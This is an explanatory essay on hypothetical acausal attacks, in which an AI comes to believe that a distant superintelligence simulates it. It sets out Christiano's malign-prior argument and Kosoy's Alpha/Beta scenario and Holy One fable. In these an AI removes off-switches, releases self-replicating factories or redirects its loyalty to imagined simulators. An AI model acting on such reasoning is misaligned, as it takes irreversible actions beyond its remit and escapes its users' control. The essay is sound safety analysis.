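# Acausal attacks on AI systems that model their user's preferences

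## What is an acausal attack on an AI?

An acausal attack on an AI is an attempt by a distant agent to influence the AI without sending it any message or physically affecting it. The attacker may live in a remote galaxy or, in some versions, in another universe. It influences the AI only through the AI's own reasoning. The AI concludes that such an agent probably exists, works out what that agent would want and do, and changes its own behaviour as a result. In the version that matters most for AI safety, the AI comes to believe that the attacker is running a simulation of it and that the world it observes is that simulation. The AI may then carry out a plan that it expects to serve its user but that does irreversible damage in the real world.

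The attack is a thought experiment. Nobody has seen one happen, and some researchers doubt that anyone will. It gets attention because the AI in the scenario has no bad motives, yet it ruins the person it is trying to help.

### Beliefs, choices and a user's wishes

The discussion assumes a standard model of a rational agent. The agent has a set of hypotheses, each a complete account of how its observations arise and what would follow from each of its actions. The probabilities it gives these hypotheses before seeing any evidence are its prior. After each observation, it updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of how good the action's outcome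 would be under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' current probabilities.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a train to Edinburgh but doesn't say whether she would rather save money or time. The assistant starts at 70% for money and 30% for time. It then finds in her records that she paid extra for an express last spring. It thinks a money-saver would do this 20% of the time and a time-saver 80% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for money and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for time. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 37% and 63%. Suppose also that the express is worth 10 points to a time-saver and −5 to a money-saver, while the slow train is worth 0 to a time-saver and 6 to a money-saver. Before the update, the slow train had the higher expected value, 4.2 against −0.5. After the update, the express has the higher expected value, 4.5 against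 2.2.

The assistant observes only bookings, typed words and the occasional complaint, and it treats what the user wants as a hidden fact that would explain them. Some proposals for safe AI work the same way. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI, describes a design in which the AI identifies its programmers as the cause of the keystrokes it receives, models them, and pursues what they really wanted it to do. Yudkowsky worries that the goal of such an AI refers to whatever causes its inputs. Anyone who can change the AI's beliefs about that cause can change what it does without changing its goal of helping.

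### Influence without a signal

"Acausal" describes cases in which the behaviour of two agents is correlated although nothing passes between them. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past* gives the example of a deterministic AI and its copy, which are far apart and see exactly the same room. Each can either send a million dollars to the other or take a thousand dollars for itself. The same program with the same inputs gives the same output, so either both send or both take. Each AI therefore learns what the other does by making its own choice, however far apart they are.

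In an acausal attack, the attacker and the AI predict each other from general principles without ever observing each other, and they need not be identical. The attacker predicts what sort of AI a young civilisation would build, and the AI predicts what sort of attacker might take an interest in it. According to Arbital, the immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the distant agent. An AI that never considers such agents therefore cannot be attacked this way, but one that reasons about them badly could be harmed even if the attacker does not exist.

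Yudkowsky calls this a remote root attack, a hacking term for taking complete control of a machine from afar. An ordinary remote attack needs a way in, such as an open network port, a stolen password or a corrupted file, and the defender can close the port or disconnect the machine. Disconnecting the machine doesn't stop an acausal attack, because the attacker sends nothing over the network.

A manipulative message is closer to an acausal attack, and one example even uses simulations. Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* retells a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong about a superintelligent AI in a box that can only compute and talk. It tells its keeper that it has made a million conscious copies of him, all hearing the same speech, and that it will torture the copies unless he lets it out. If the keeper believes this, he must put his chance of being the original at one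 in a million and one. But the boxed AI has to speak to him, so he can leave the room or decide that it is lying. In an acausal attack, the victim has no speaker to walk away from, because it works out the message itself from its best guesses about who might be simulating it.

Acausal trade also takes place without contact between the parties, but it benefits both sides. Alexander starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. His players sit in separate rooms and cannot talk, but each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can therefore check that the other would accept a deal to cooperate and stick to it, so they cooperate. Alexander then imagines a superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible but spares a small civilisation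 in its own universe. In exchange, a kinder superintelligence in a second universe turns an uninhabited star into paperclips. Each gives up something it values less than what it gets. In an acausal attack, the attacker gains at the user's expense. The AI believes it is helping its user and need not think it is bargaining with anyone.

It is disputed whether acausal trade is possible. Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues against Alexander that it is impossible, whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect, and also sees a problem in how anyone could distinguish a simulated universe from a real one. The attack could survive both objections. A trade requires that each side can count on the other to deliver, but an attack only requires one party to reach a conclusion, even a false one. The attacker also depends on simulation being difficult to tell from reality.

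It is also debatable whether "attack" is the right word. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes Wyeth's earlier intuition that if an AI reasons properly and takes seriously that it may be in a simulation, it is right to do so. On that view, people should take the possibility seriously too, and no attack has occurred. Wyeth has since moved away from that position. The word fits in at least one respect, because any attacker would choose its simulations in order to steer the AI, even if the AI's belief is reasonable.

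### The simulation hypothesis

The belief at the centre of the attack resembles the better-known idea that we live in a simulation. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations at our stage reach technological maturity; almost no mature civilisations care to simulate their own history; or almost all people with experiences like ours live in a simulation. The case for the third, if the first two are false, is that a mature civilisation would have enough computing power for even a few enthusiasts to simulate far more ancestors than ever really lived. A person who cannot tell whether she is real or simulated should therefore think she is probably simulated. If there are 999 simulated people for every real one, her chance of being real is one in a thousand.

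This differs from older sceptical doubts about whether the world is real. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, attributes the difference to a dependency between beliefs. If we expect our civilisation to run many simulations of its ancestry one day, we should think we are probably in one now. A sceptic about dreams or deceiving demons can't argue this way, because nothing we ordinarily expect of the future makes the demon likely.

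Someone who accepts Bostrom's simulation argument learns little about the simulators' goals and could go on living much as before. The simulation hypothesis in an acausal attack is far more specific. Under this hypothesis, an attacker computes the AI's observations in order to influence the AI, and will at some point let the simulated world stop behaving like Earth. Until this departure, the AI sees the same user, requests and news as it would on Earth. Afterward, its actions have whatever consequences the attacker has arranged.

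The hypothesis is hard to refute because the simulation matches Earth until the departure. In the train example, if both kinds of traveller had been equally likely to buy the express ticket, finding the receipt would have left the assistant's probabilities at 70% and 30%. In the same way, observations that are equally likely on Earth and in the simulation do not change the ratio between the probabilities of the two hypotheses. The departure makes the hypothesis dangerous because an AI that expects a departure may see a reason to prepare for it. An AI that believed it lived in a perfect and permanent copy of Earth would have little reason to behave differently from one that believed it was on Earth.

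The attacker's motive is that an early AI might one day control every star system it can reach, and Arbital suggests that simulating many copies of the AI would take far fewer resources than the attacker could gain. The attacker would prefer that the AI merely expect the simulations, so that nobody has to run them. A reply beneath the article points out that an AI good enough at predicting the attacker would recognize that the simulations would not be run, in which case the attacker would run them.

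Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default if three conditions hold. First, the AI reasons about what causes its inputs. Second, it thinks that distant superintelligences probably care about what happens in our part of the universe and probably use a "logical" decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that others may be predicting its choice. Third, a change in the AI's beliefs about its surroundings can redirect its goals. The first condition is hard to avoid in any AI that understands its situation. The second is much more open to doubt. An assistant that looks for its user behind the keystrokes seems to meet the third almost by definition.

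### Where the idea came from

The earliest known proposal to sway an AI with simulations came from Rolf Nelson, who suggested in 2007 on SL4, an online discussion list, that a friendly AI could use them to influence a hostile one. The essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea from there to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where it appears briefly as "anthropic capture", and defends using such arguments to get a hostile AI to leave humanity alive. In these proposals, humans and their allies use the same mechanism as the attack.

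Two texts, both in circulation by the end of 2016, presented the idea as a concern about AIs that people build for their own use. One was an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the universal prior, which weights every computer program by its length, giving shorter programs more weight. Christiano argued that some of these programs would contain whole universes with intelligent inhabitants, who might try to manipulate the prior's predictions wherever somebody was using them for important decisions. The other was the Arbital article, which Yudkowsky and other editors last updated in March 2016. It credits Christiano with noticing the security problem. In the comments underneath, Christiano wrote that he thought several people had seen the point before he wrote about it, and that researchers would do better to deal with the less weird failures first.

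Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains Christiano's argument at greater length. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list by abramdemski last updated in February 2026, has ten posts on the subject, several of them sceptical. One sceptic, the blogger nostalgebraist, objects in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that no computer can calculate the universal prior, so it is unclear how beings inside a program could search for the places where somebody is using it.

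In 2018 Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, and treated its mistakes about the world as a separate, less urgent problem. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, used an acausal attack as a counterexample in her review of that proposal. In such an attack, an AI with good motives could cause a catastrophe because it was mistaken about the world. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that this could happen but saw no argument that it was likely, or more likely than an AI wanting the wrong things.

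Much of their disagreement is about how an AI would actually behave. It might give the simulation hypothesis a high probability, or it might notice the idea and move on. Even a high probability would be harmless if the AI did the same things either way, so someone who fears the attack also has to show how the belief leads to actions that hurt the real user. Christiano expected an AI to learn from experience and drop the belief after it had wrongly taken itself to be in a simulation a hundred times. The reply on the Arbital page was that the belief might not be wrong if the attacker really had run a million copies. If experience does not correct the AI, a designer has to protect the user, perhaps by making the AI ask before it acts or by keeping such hypotheses out of its prior, without leaving it too timid or too ignorant to be useful.

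## How does a wish to help become a catastrophic plan?

Helpful assistants often make mistakes, but most do little harm. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives the example of an assistant that goes to the shop for apples because it thinks its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. The user can eat an apple or send the assistant back. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah wrote that an AI trying to do what we want could certainly make mistakes but seemed much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Vanessa Kosoy's counterexample depends on a single mistake about the world.

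### Alpha and Beta

Kosoy calls the AI Alpha and the attacker Beta. Alpha has superhuman abilities and serves its user. Suppose Alpha has come to believe that Beta probably runs the world Alpha sees.

The simulation has to match Earth until the departure, so it must include the user, what she says to Alpha, and how she responds to Alpha's replies.

Beta does get to choose the departure. It wants an Alpha on Earth to take some irreversible step that serves Beta's goals, so it designs the simulation so that the user's life goes wonderfully once Alpha has taken that step. Alpha predicts this and takes the step because it expects to do her a great deal of good. But Alpha is actually on Earth, where the step has its ordinary consequences, which are disastrous for the user and which nobody can undo.

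The scenario doesn't depend on what the step is. Suppose, for example, that the user asks Alpha to bring cheap electricity to her country, and Alpha knows how to build a factory that makes both solar panels and more factories. On Earth, the sensible plan is to build one factory with an off switch and see how it goes. Under the simulation hypothesis, a different plan looks much better. If Alpha leaves out the off switch and sets the factories to build whatever Beta wants, Beta will rewrite the simulated world so that the country has free power and nobody there falls ill. Alpha goes ahead, and on Earth the factories spread over the farmland and fill it with things that no human wants but Beta does, because Beta cares how matter on Earth is arranged.

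The dangerous hypotheses are those in which nothing unusual happens until Alpha has acted, because Alpha can't test them in advance. If Beta's simulation instead had the sky turning green on Monday and the factories starting up on Tuesday, an Alpha on Earth would see a blue sky on Monday and reject the hypothesis. With a dangerous hypothesis, Alpha finds out the truth only when the free power fails to arrive, and by then the factories are out of control. Asking the user first might not prevent this, since Alpha may expect the simulated user to approve.

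### The Holy One

Alpha cares about its user throughout this scenario, but Beta's attack makes it wrongly predict what will happen after it acts. Beta could also attack Alpha's loyalties by giving it reason to think that it ought to serve the simulators. Kosoy later wrote a fable that contains both kinds of attack.

In the fable, a being wakes inside a chalk circle with no memory of its past. Seven wizards stand around it, and their leader, El'Azar, calls it the Holy One. He explains that a botched spell has weakened the fabric of the cosmos, that monsters are gnawing at the weak spot, and that the wizards have spent thirty years learning to summon a being clever enough to mend it. The Holy One notices that it strongly wants to help whoever summoned it. It studies the world, soon knows far more than the local scholars, and finds that the repair would be easy.

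But it keeps wondering why it is the Holy One and not El'Azar or a milkmaid in some village. To answer this, it invents metacosmology, the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want. It works out that many civilisations would simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view, so that the Holy One would conclude it was being simulated. It decides that these simulators are its true summoners and sets about giving them what they want.

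The Holy One still wants to help its summoner, as it did when it woke up, but it now believes its summoner is the simulators rather than El'Azar. This attack on its loyalties could work even if the Holy One expected the simulated world to follow its usual laws forever, as long as it could estimate what the simulators wanted.

Kosoy adds an alternative ending in which the Holy One has instead estimated how the simulators will later change the world, so that the world stops obeying its apparent laws. This attack targets the Holy One's forecasts, so even a Holy One devoted to El'Azar could destroy his world by preparing for a change that never came.

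The attack on loyalties works only if the AI's goal identifies its master by a description that the attacker can satisfy, such as "whoever summoned me" or "whoever causes the keystrokes I receive". The resulting error also goes beyond those that *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* allows for in a well-meaning assistant, such as misunderstanding an instruction, overlooking a side effect or accidentally building another, unaligned AI. An assistant that makes one of these errors still knows whom it is working for.

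A reader of the fable objected that a human in the Holy One's place wouldn't think like this. A person would become attached to El'Azar himself, as well as to the ideas of helping the summoner and mending the cosmos. If these attachments conflicted, the attachment to El'Azar would usually outweigh the attachments to abstract ideas. The reader was confident that no argument from metacosmology could make him stab his own family, and asked why El'Azar would go to the trouble of making the Holy One devoted to the abstract idea of a summoner.

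Kosoy answered with another case. Suppose you became highly confident that you and your family were in a simulation, and that the simulators would send all of you to hell unless you stabbed your family. If you did stab them, they would come back to life and all of you would go to heaven. Stabbing them for their own good still sounds absurd, but surgeons cut people open for their own good, and some people have done strange things because they believed in heaven and hell.

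I think both of them have a point, about different attacks. 

The reader's objection holds for the attack on loyalties, because an AI devoted to one person has no reason to switch to somebody else who fits a description. But Kosoy's answer describes an attack on forecasts, and devotion doesn't protect against that. The person with the knife, for example, acts because she loves her family.

### How sure does Alpha have to be?

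Whether Alpha acts depends on how much is at stake in each world as well as on how likely it thinks the simulation is. Let *p* be the probability that Alpha gives to the simulation hypothesis. Suppose that the plan is worth +100 to the user if the hypothesis is true and −10,000 if Alpha is on Earth, and that doing nothing is worth 0 in both cases. The expected value of the plan is

100*p* − 10,000(1 − *p*).

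This is positive when *p* is greater than 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990, so an Alpha that was 98% sure of being in a simulation would leave the factories alone.

Now suppose that Beta offers more. If the plan is worth 1,000,000 to the user in the simulation, Alpha acts when *p* is greater than 10,000/1,010,000, or about 0.0099. It would then release the factories even if it were almost 99% sure that it was on Earth and that doing so would ruin her. In general, if the promised gain is *G* and the loss on Earth is *L*, the plan wins when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *G*). With the loss fixed at 10,000, the threshold falls as follows:

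| Promised gain to the user | Alpha acts if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% |

The attacker, Beta, in effect chooses the stakes, and it can use threats as well as promises, as in the story of heaven and hell. If the plan gains the simulated user only 100, but doing nothing loses her 1,000,000, the threshold is again about 1%. A cautious Alpha might look for a compromise, such as one factory with an off switch, that would do some good in the simulation and little harm on Earth. But Beta also decides which actions to reward, and it can choose not to reward compromises.

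Beta can only offer what it is willing to deliver in at least some of its simulations, because an Alpha that predicts Beta well would recognize a bluff. Delivering might take little effort, though. If Alpha measures the user's welfare by a score that she types in, Beta only has to make the simulated user type a large number.

Other attackers' offers could also stop the plan. Suppose that Alpha gives Beta's simulation a probability of 2%, and that Beta offers 1,000,000 for releasing the factories. The plan's expected value is 20,000 − 9,800 = 10,200, so Alpha releases them. But suppose Alpha also gives a probability of 1.5% to a simulation run by a rival, Gamma, that offers 1,000,000 for leaving the factories alone. Releasing them is now worth 20,000 − 9,650 = 10,350, and doing nothing is worth 15,000, so Alpha does nothing. A low-probability attack like Beta's therefore succeeds only if Alpha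 has reason to think that attackers want one thing much more often than its opposite, and that reason would have to come from metacosmology.

Comparing stakes can also protect the user. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* describes an oracle (an AI that answers questions) that tells a human he doesn't exist. The post attributes this mostly to the oracle reasoning with probabilities instead of expected values. To an AI that cares about the whole future of a universe, the real world might matter far more than a small simulation. If acting would lose a trillion units of value on Earth but gain a million in the simulation, Alpha would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that it was in the simulation before it acted.

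This helps less if Alpha is a personal assistant that cares only about how one woman's life goes. Her life is the same size in both worlds, and Beta may need few resources to improve a simulated life.

A designer could instead bound utility, the number that measures how good an outcome is for the user. Suppose it must stay between −10,000 and +10,000. If Beta only makes promises, the most it can offer is 10,000, and Alpha acts only if *p* is above 50%. If Beta promises the best possible outcome for acting and threatens the worst for doing nothing, the difference between the two outcomes is 20,000 and the threshold drops to a third.

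More generally, let *R* be the distance between the worst and best possible outcomes. Beta can lower the threshold to *L*/(*L* + *R*) by combining a promise with a threat. A bound therefore stops Beta from using a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous reward to get Alpha to cause a huge catastrophe. It gives less protection against smaller harms. For example, Beta can get Alpha to make the outcome for the user worse by a hundredth of *R* when *p* is only about 1%. Because the loss on Earth can't be larger than *R*, the threshold can't be higher than one half, so a bound alone won't stop the attack if Alpha thinks it is *probably* in a simulation, as in Kosoy's scenario.

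### Why the plan can be so competent

An agent can be confused and still act competently, though people usually expect a confused agent to act in a confused way. Alpha could believe something as strange as the simulation hypothesis and still carry out its next plan well. Similarly, a surgeon who has been handed the wrong patient's scan can remove a healthy kidney perfectly, and her training and steady hands make it more certain that the kidney comes out.

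Alpha is in a similar position. Everything it has learned about engineering, money and people is true on Earth, so its factories run and its suppliers deliver on time. Alpha is wrong only about what comes after the step, but it uses all its abilities to act on that false belief. Kosoy concluded that a well-intentioned mistake could take the form of a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for the user.

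Alpha's competence also removes some of the user's ordinary protection against bad plans. Many such plans fail because a part breaks, a permit doesn't come through or an engineer asks an awkward question. Alpha thinks each of these setbacks would deprive its user of a wonderful future, so the more it wants to help her, the harder it will work to plan around them.

This is worse than an accidental false belief because Beta chooses the departure for its effects. An assistant that mistakenly believes its user likes apples has no particular tendency to do something terrible. Beta, however, can consider many departures and choose one that leads an AI like Alpha to do what Beta wants. Alpha then optimises the plan for success, even though the plan serves Beta's ends. In the exchange with Shah, Kosoy compared this to giving a malicious superintelligence access to our universe, even though the only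 superintelligence on Earth is the one trying to help.

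## Why would an AI think that it is probably in a simulation?

Beta's attack works only if Alpha gives the simulation hypothesis a high enough probability before the departure. Alpha's observations can't favour either world until then, so any difference between their probabilities has to come from Alpha's prior.

The most precise argument that Alpha would favour the simulation assumes that Alpha uses the universal prior. No computer can calculate this prior, and Kosoy thinks the attack would work against other priors that favour simple explanations. But the universal prior has an exact definition, so people on both sides can work out how much each part of a hypothesis lowers its prior probability.

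### A penalty for every bit

Suppose that everything Alpha observes arrives as a string of 0s and 1s. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints such a string. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of a string is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with it. If Alpha has seen 0101, it predicts the next bit by comparing the total weight of the programs that start by printing 01010 with the total weight of those that start by printing 01011.

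If two programs have both printed everything that Alpha has seen so far, their relative probability depends only on their lengths. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Ten bits is little more than a computer uses to store one typed letter, but a program that is 10 bits shorter than the other is 2^10 = 1024 times as likely. If there are no other candidates, its probability is 1024/1025, or about 0.999.

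A lead of 10 bits would therefore be enough for Beta even if it promised a gain of only 100, which required a probability above 99.0%. If Beta's program were instead 10 bits longer than the true one, Alpha would give it a probability of about 0.1%, which would still be enough if Beta promised a gain of 100,000,000.

The prior is attractive because it guarantees a limit on the predictor's mistakes. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, measures these mistakes as a loss of 1 bit when the predictor gave a probability of one half to what happened, 2 bits when it gave one quarter, and so on. The total loss of a predictor that mixes programs in this way exceeds the total loss of any program in the mix by at most that program's length in bits. If a 600-bit program describes Alpha's world perfectly, Alpha's total loss can't exceed 600 bits, however long Alpha runs.

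The guarantee doesn't show that shorter programs are more likely to be true. As Sterkenburg points out, the predictor is reliable because every hypothesis gets some weight, and it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. Alpha's confidence that it is in a simulation would depend on that preference.

A program's length also depends on the programming language. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the size of a program for the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, as 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. The difference between the shortest and the longest is 90 bytes, or 720 bits, which changes the program's weight by a factor with 217 digits. A program written in one language can be run in another by adding an interpreter of fixed length, which limits the difference for any given pair of languages. But that interpreter can be arbitrarily long. A designer who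 chose Alpha's language for convenience could make Beta's universe look extremely likely or extremely unlikely without knowing it.

### A shortcut through another universe

The shortest program for a task is sometimes indirect. Xu imagines a version of the Python programming language in which the programmer has to type every letter of a command ten times. Python's exec command runs any text in quotation marks as a program. The quickest way to write almost anything in Xu's version is therefore to type exec, with each letter repeated ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks.

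Similarly, the shortest program that predicts Alpha's observations might simulate somebody else's universe. Suppose Alpha wants to predict what its user will type next. One program simulates the user and her room. Another simulates our whole universe from the beginning and picks out her keyboard. The second program needs far more computation, but only a program's length counts, and the starting state of a universe may be easier to write down than a room with a person in it. A third program simulates a different universe, with simpler laws, whose inhabitants simulate ours.

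Christiano argued in 2016 that programs of this third kind may dominate the universal prior when somebody uses it for an important decision. His argument starts from the idea that a short program can specify a rich universe. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Xu allows 6 bytes for these rules, 8 bytes for a starting pattern on an eight-by-eight square, and 2 bytes for a rule about which cell to read and how often, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Nobody has found a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, though, and Xu estimates that specifying a universe with such life would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes.

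Suppose that intelligent beings evolve in one of these universes and want to influence other universes. They discover that a short program could produce their world. They infer that anyone who uses the universal prior gives that program some weight, so events in their world affect somebody else's predictions. We could try the same thing. For example, one possible program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could choose what it prints by moving iron.

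That program is too long to have much weight. The beings would look for places that a shorter program might read, such as the cells that were on at the start. They would use those places to write what an important decision-maker elsewhere observes. The program that contains them is then a malign hypothesis, because they would keep what they write accurate only until a wrong prediction served their goals.

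*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes the kind of decision that might interest the simulators. People ask a universal predictor what someone will say after thinking for a year in a sealed room. They act on the answer without waiting for the year to pass, so whoever controls the prediction also controls what they do.

Xu argues that a malign hypothesis doesn't need an extra instruction to go wrong at the right moment, so it need not be longer than an honest one for that reason. The program contains only the laws, the starting state and the rule for reading the output. The beings decide for themselves when to deceive, just as a program that simulated our universe would include every lie people have told without listing any of them.

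The beings can also concentrate on the places that matter to them. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the beings' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to target. A neutral program would need about 30 to 40 extra bits to single out those cases. The beings' program doesn't need them, because the beings work out for themselves where to aim. Writers on the subject call this saving the anthropic update.

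### Bridge rules

A universe with intelligent life in it still takes many bits to describe, so Beta's program can be shorter overall only if it saves more bits than that elsewhere. The largest saving may come from the way Alpha's hypotheses refer to Alpha.

An agent that uses the universal prior is a Cartesian agent, meaning its hypotheses are about its own inputs and outputs, as if it stood outside the world. It needs a program that prints exactly what its camera records. A complete physics of our universe describes every star and dust cloud as well as the camera, so the program also needs a bridge rule that specifies where in that universe to read off the observations.

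For the true hypothesis, this rule could be long. If there are 10^22 stars, picking out the Sun by number takes about 73 bits. The rule must then specify the right planet, year and camera, and how to convert the electric charges on the camera's chip into 0s and 1s in the right order. The camera's makers had no reason to make this easy to describe in terms of fundamental physics.

Beta can write Alpha's observations in whatever part of its universe has the shortest description, and it has every reason to do so. In a discussion beneath *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critique by Michael Cohen, Christiano compares people who happened to make a camera with a civilisation that deliberately builds a beacon. He thinks the comparison favours the beacon by a huge margin.

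In Kosoy's fable, the Holy One wonders why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid, which is a question about its own bridge rule. Kosoy thinks the attack succeeds because malign hypotheses need fewer bits for their bridge rules.

Some invented figures show how this could work:

| Part of the program | Alpha is on Earth | Beta simulates Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 400 bits | 440 bits |
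| Where to read the observations | 200 bits | 20 bits |
| Which AI Beta imitates | none | 130 bits |
| Total | 600 bits | 590 bits |

Beta's universe is harder to describe here, but its program is still 10 bits shorter, so Alpha is 99.9% sure that it is in the simulation. If Beta's choice of which AI to imitate took 150 bits instead of 130, Alpha would be 99.9% sure that it is on Earth.

A change of 20 bits reversed the conclusion, and Xu's estimate for the attackers' universe alone ranges from 80 to 8,000 bits, so nobody can settle the question by estimating each length and adding them up. A useful method has to compare the two programs directly, so that most of the unknown lengths cancel.

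### A planet and its copy

Wei Dai made such a comparison in a reply to Cole Wyeth, who quotes it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The comparison uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(*x*), which is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. K(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given *y* as input. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same measure to define the universal prior, giving hypothesis number *i* on a fixed list a weight of 2^−K(*i*).

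Dai supposes that Alpha's universe and Beta's have the same laws but different starting conditions. The program for an Alpha on Earth then has length

K(laws) + K(our start | laws) + K(location of Earth | laws, our start),

and the program for an Alpha in one of Beta's simulations has length

K(laws) + K(Beta's start | laws) + K(location of the simulation | laws, Beta's start).

The first terms are identical, and the second are similar if both universes begin in a simple state. Beta's civilisation, computers and plans add nothing here, because they develop from the starting conditions under the laws. The third terms locate a planet in one universe and a simulation in the other. If these are about equally long, each simulation has about the same weight as the real Earth.

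Dai then supposes that Beta runs a trillion simulations. Together they would outweigh Earth by a trillion to one, a lead of about 40 bits. That lead also depends on civilisations like Beta's not being much rarer than ones like ours. If only one in a thousand civilisations went on to run such simulations, the lead would fall to about 30 bits.

The number of simulations may not matter so much. Bostrom's simulation argument depends directly on that number because it treats all copies as equally likely. Under the universal prior, copies are equally likely only if equally long programs pick them out.

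Suppose that a program finds things by coordinates and that every set of coordinates takes 200 bits. Each simulation then gets as much weight as Earth, and a trillion of them get a trillion times as much, as Dai says. But a program could instead search for Beta's simulations and then choose one by its number. If the search takes 100 bits and the number takes 40, each simulation contributes a factor of 2^−140. A trillion of them together contribute about 2^−100, the same as a single simulation, which wouldn't need a number. A reply beneath Wyeth's post makes the same point, that Beta doesn't gain a factor of a trillion by running a trillion simulations instead of one.

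The program for the true hypothesis can also search. For example, it could look for inhabited planets instead of listing Earth's coordinates. Wyeth concludes that the comparison is roughly between the length of Beta's physics and the length of a pointer to Alpha's sensors. Beta has an advantage because it only imitates decision-makers, so its program needs no code to rule out the insides of stars as sources of observations, while the true program has to specify that the observations come from a robot or a brain.

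But Wyeth doubts that this advantage can be large. Intelligent life takes over Beta's universe, so the physics of that universe provides a short description of intelligence. A program for the true hypothesis could use this description by simulating Beta's universe, finding what takes over, and then looking for the same sort of thing in ours. This would lengthen the program by little more than the length of a description of Beta's physics.

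### The cost of guessing

Beta has never seen Earth, so it has to guess which AIs exist there. Critics raised this difficulty in the debate over whether humans could use simulations to persuade a hostile AI to spare them. If Beta has 2^*N* equally plausible candidates and simulates only one, the hypothesis that it simulates this particular Alpha loses *N* bits. To cover all the candidates, Beta needs about a trillion simulations when *N* is 40 and about 10^301 when *N* is 1,000.

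The critics expect *N* to be large, and they compare Beta's problem to predicting a gas that was released from one corner of a chamber long ago. Beta could easily write down positions and speeds for the particles that look right today. But in almost all of these invented arrangements, the particles would not gather in the corner if they retraced their paths. Similarly, Beta could invent a realistic planet with a realistic AI on it, but our universe produced almost none of the planets Beta could invent.

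With enough computing power, Beta could avoid inventing planets by running simple universes from their beginnings and copying the AIs that appear in them. It would then be choosing among real AIs, and *N* would be the number of bits needed to pick out Alpha from the rest. The true hypothesis also has to pick out Alpha, so much of *N* would cancel when the two hypotheses are compared.

A defender of bargaining with a hostile AI argues instead that the AI can't tell an invented planet from a real one either. Suppose that half of all civilisations survive the invention of AI, and that each survivor runs two simulations in which a hostile AI takes over. There are then two simulated hostile AIs for every real one, so a hostile AI that knew only this should think it has a two-thirds chance of being simulated. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared and that the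 inhabitants have two eyes. These details are surprising, but equally so whether the AI is real or simulated, so the probability remains two-thirds.

This answer is more convincing for an AI with limited computing power than for the universal prior. The prior's definition covers whatever each program would print, however long it had to run. An invented planet therefore requires extra bits even if no real AI could tell that Beta had invented it.

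Beta also has to guess where a program would read its universe. It gets no evidence about this, because the reading leaves no trace in the universe. In his exchange with Christiano, Cohen gives the example of a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write 0, 1 or nothing. That allows 3^80 possible rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which Beta can't reduce by thinking, however intelligent it is.

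Christiano replied that the rules that read Alpha's camera are also a tiny fraction of the total, so Beta only needs more rules to read its message than read the camera. It can write that message in many places at once, such as the most energetic events in its universe, star-sized clumps of matter, or a quadrillion cameras. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe any rule that reads one particular camera, and said he would find a simpler rule that reads something an advanced civilisation could control. He conceded that a camera on Earth has some advantage, because it exists earlier in history and in a less crowded world.

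The true hypothesis needs a reading rule too, so Cohen's 127 bits aren't simply a disadvantage for Beta. I think Christiano is right about this. But he supports his "huge margin" with examples rather than a calculation, and a margin of only 20 bits in either direction would determine what Alpha believes.

### What Beta's universe would need

Wyeth lists several other conditions for the attackers' universe. It must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve in it. If the program described intelligence explicitly, the same description could be used to point directly to Alpha, without going through the attackers' universe. The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects would be a philosophical mistake. They also need a lot of computing power, and they may have to coordinate with attackers from elsewhere.

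Life probably also has to evolve fairly early, because a program may need many bits to specify a late moment at which to start reading. Xu replies that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. For example, a typical hundred-digit number takes about 330 bits to specify, but "10 to the power 99" takes far fewer. Beta could prepare its message for a moment with such a short description, as long as its civilisation lasted until then.

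If only one simple universe in a thousand met a given condition, Beta would lose about 10 bits by requiring it. With six independent conditions of that kind, Beta would lose 60 bits, more than the 30 to 40 bits it gains from the anthropic update by Xu's figures. Beta would then depend on having a shorter bridge rule.

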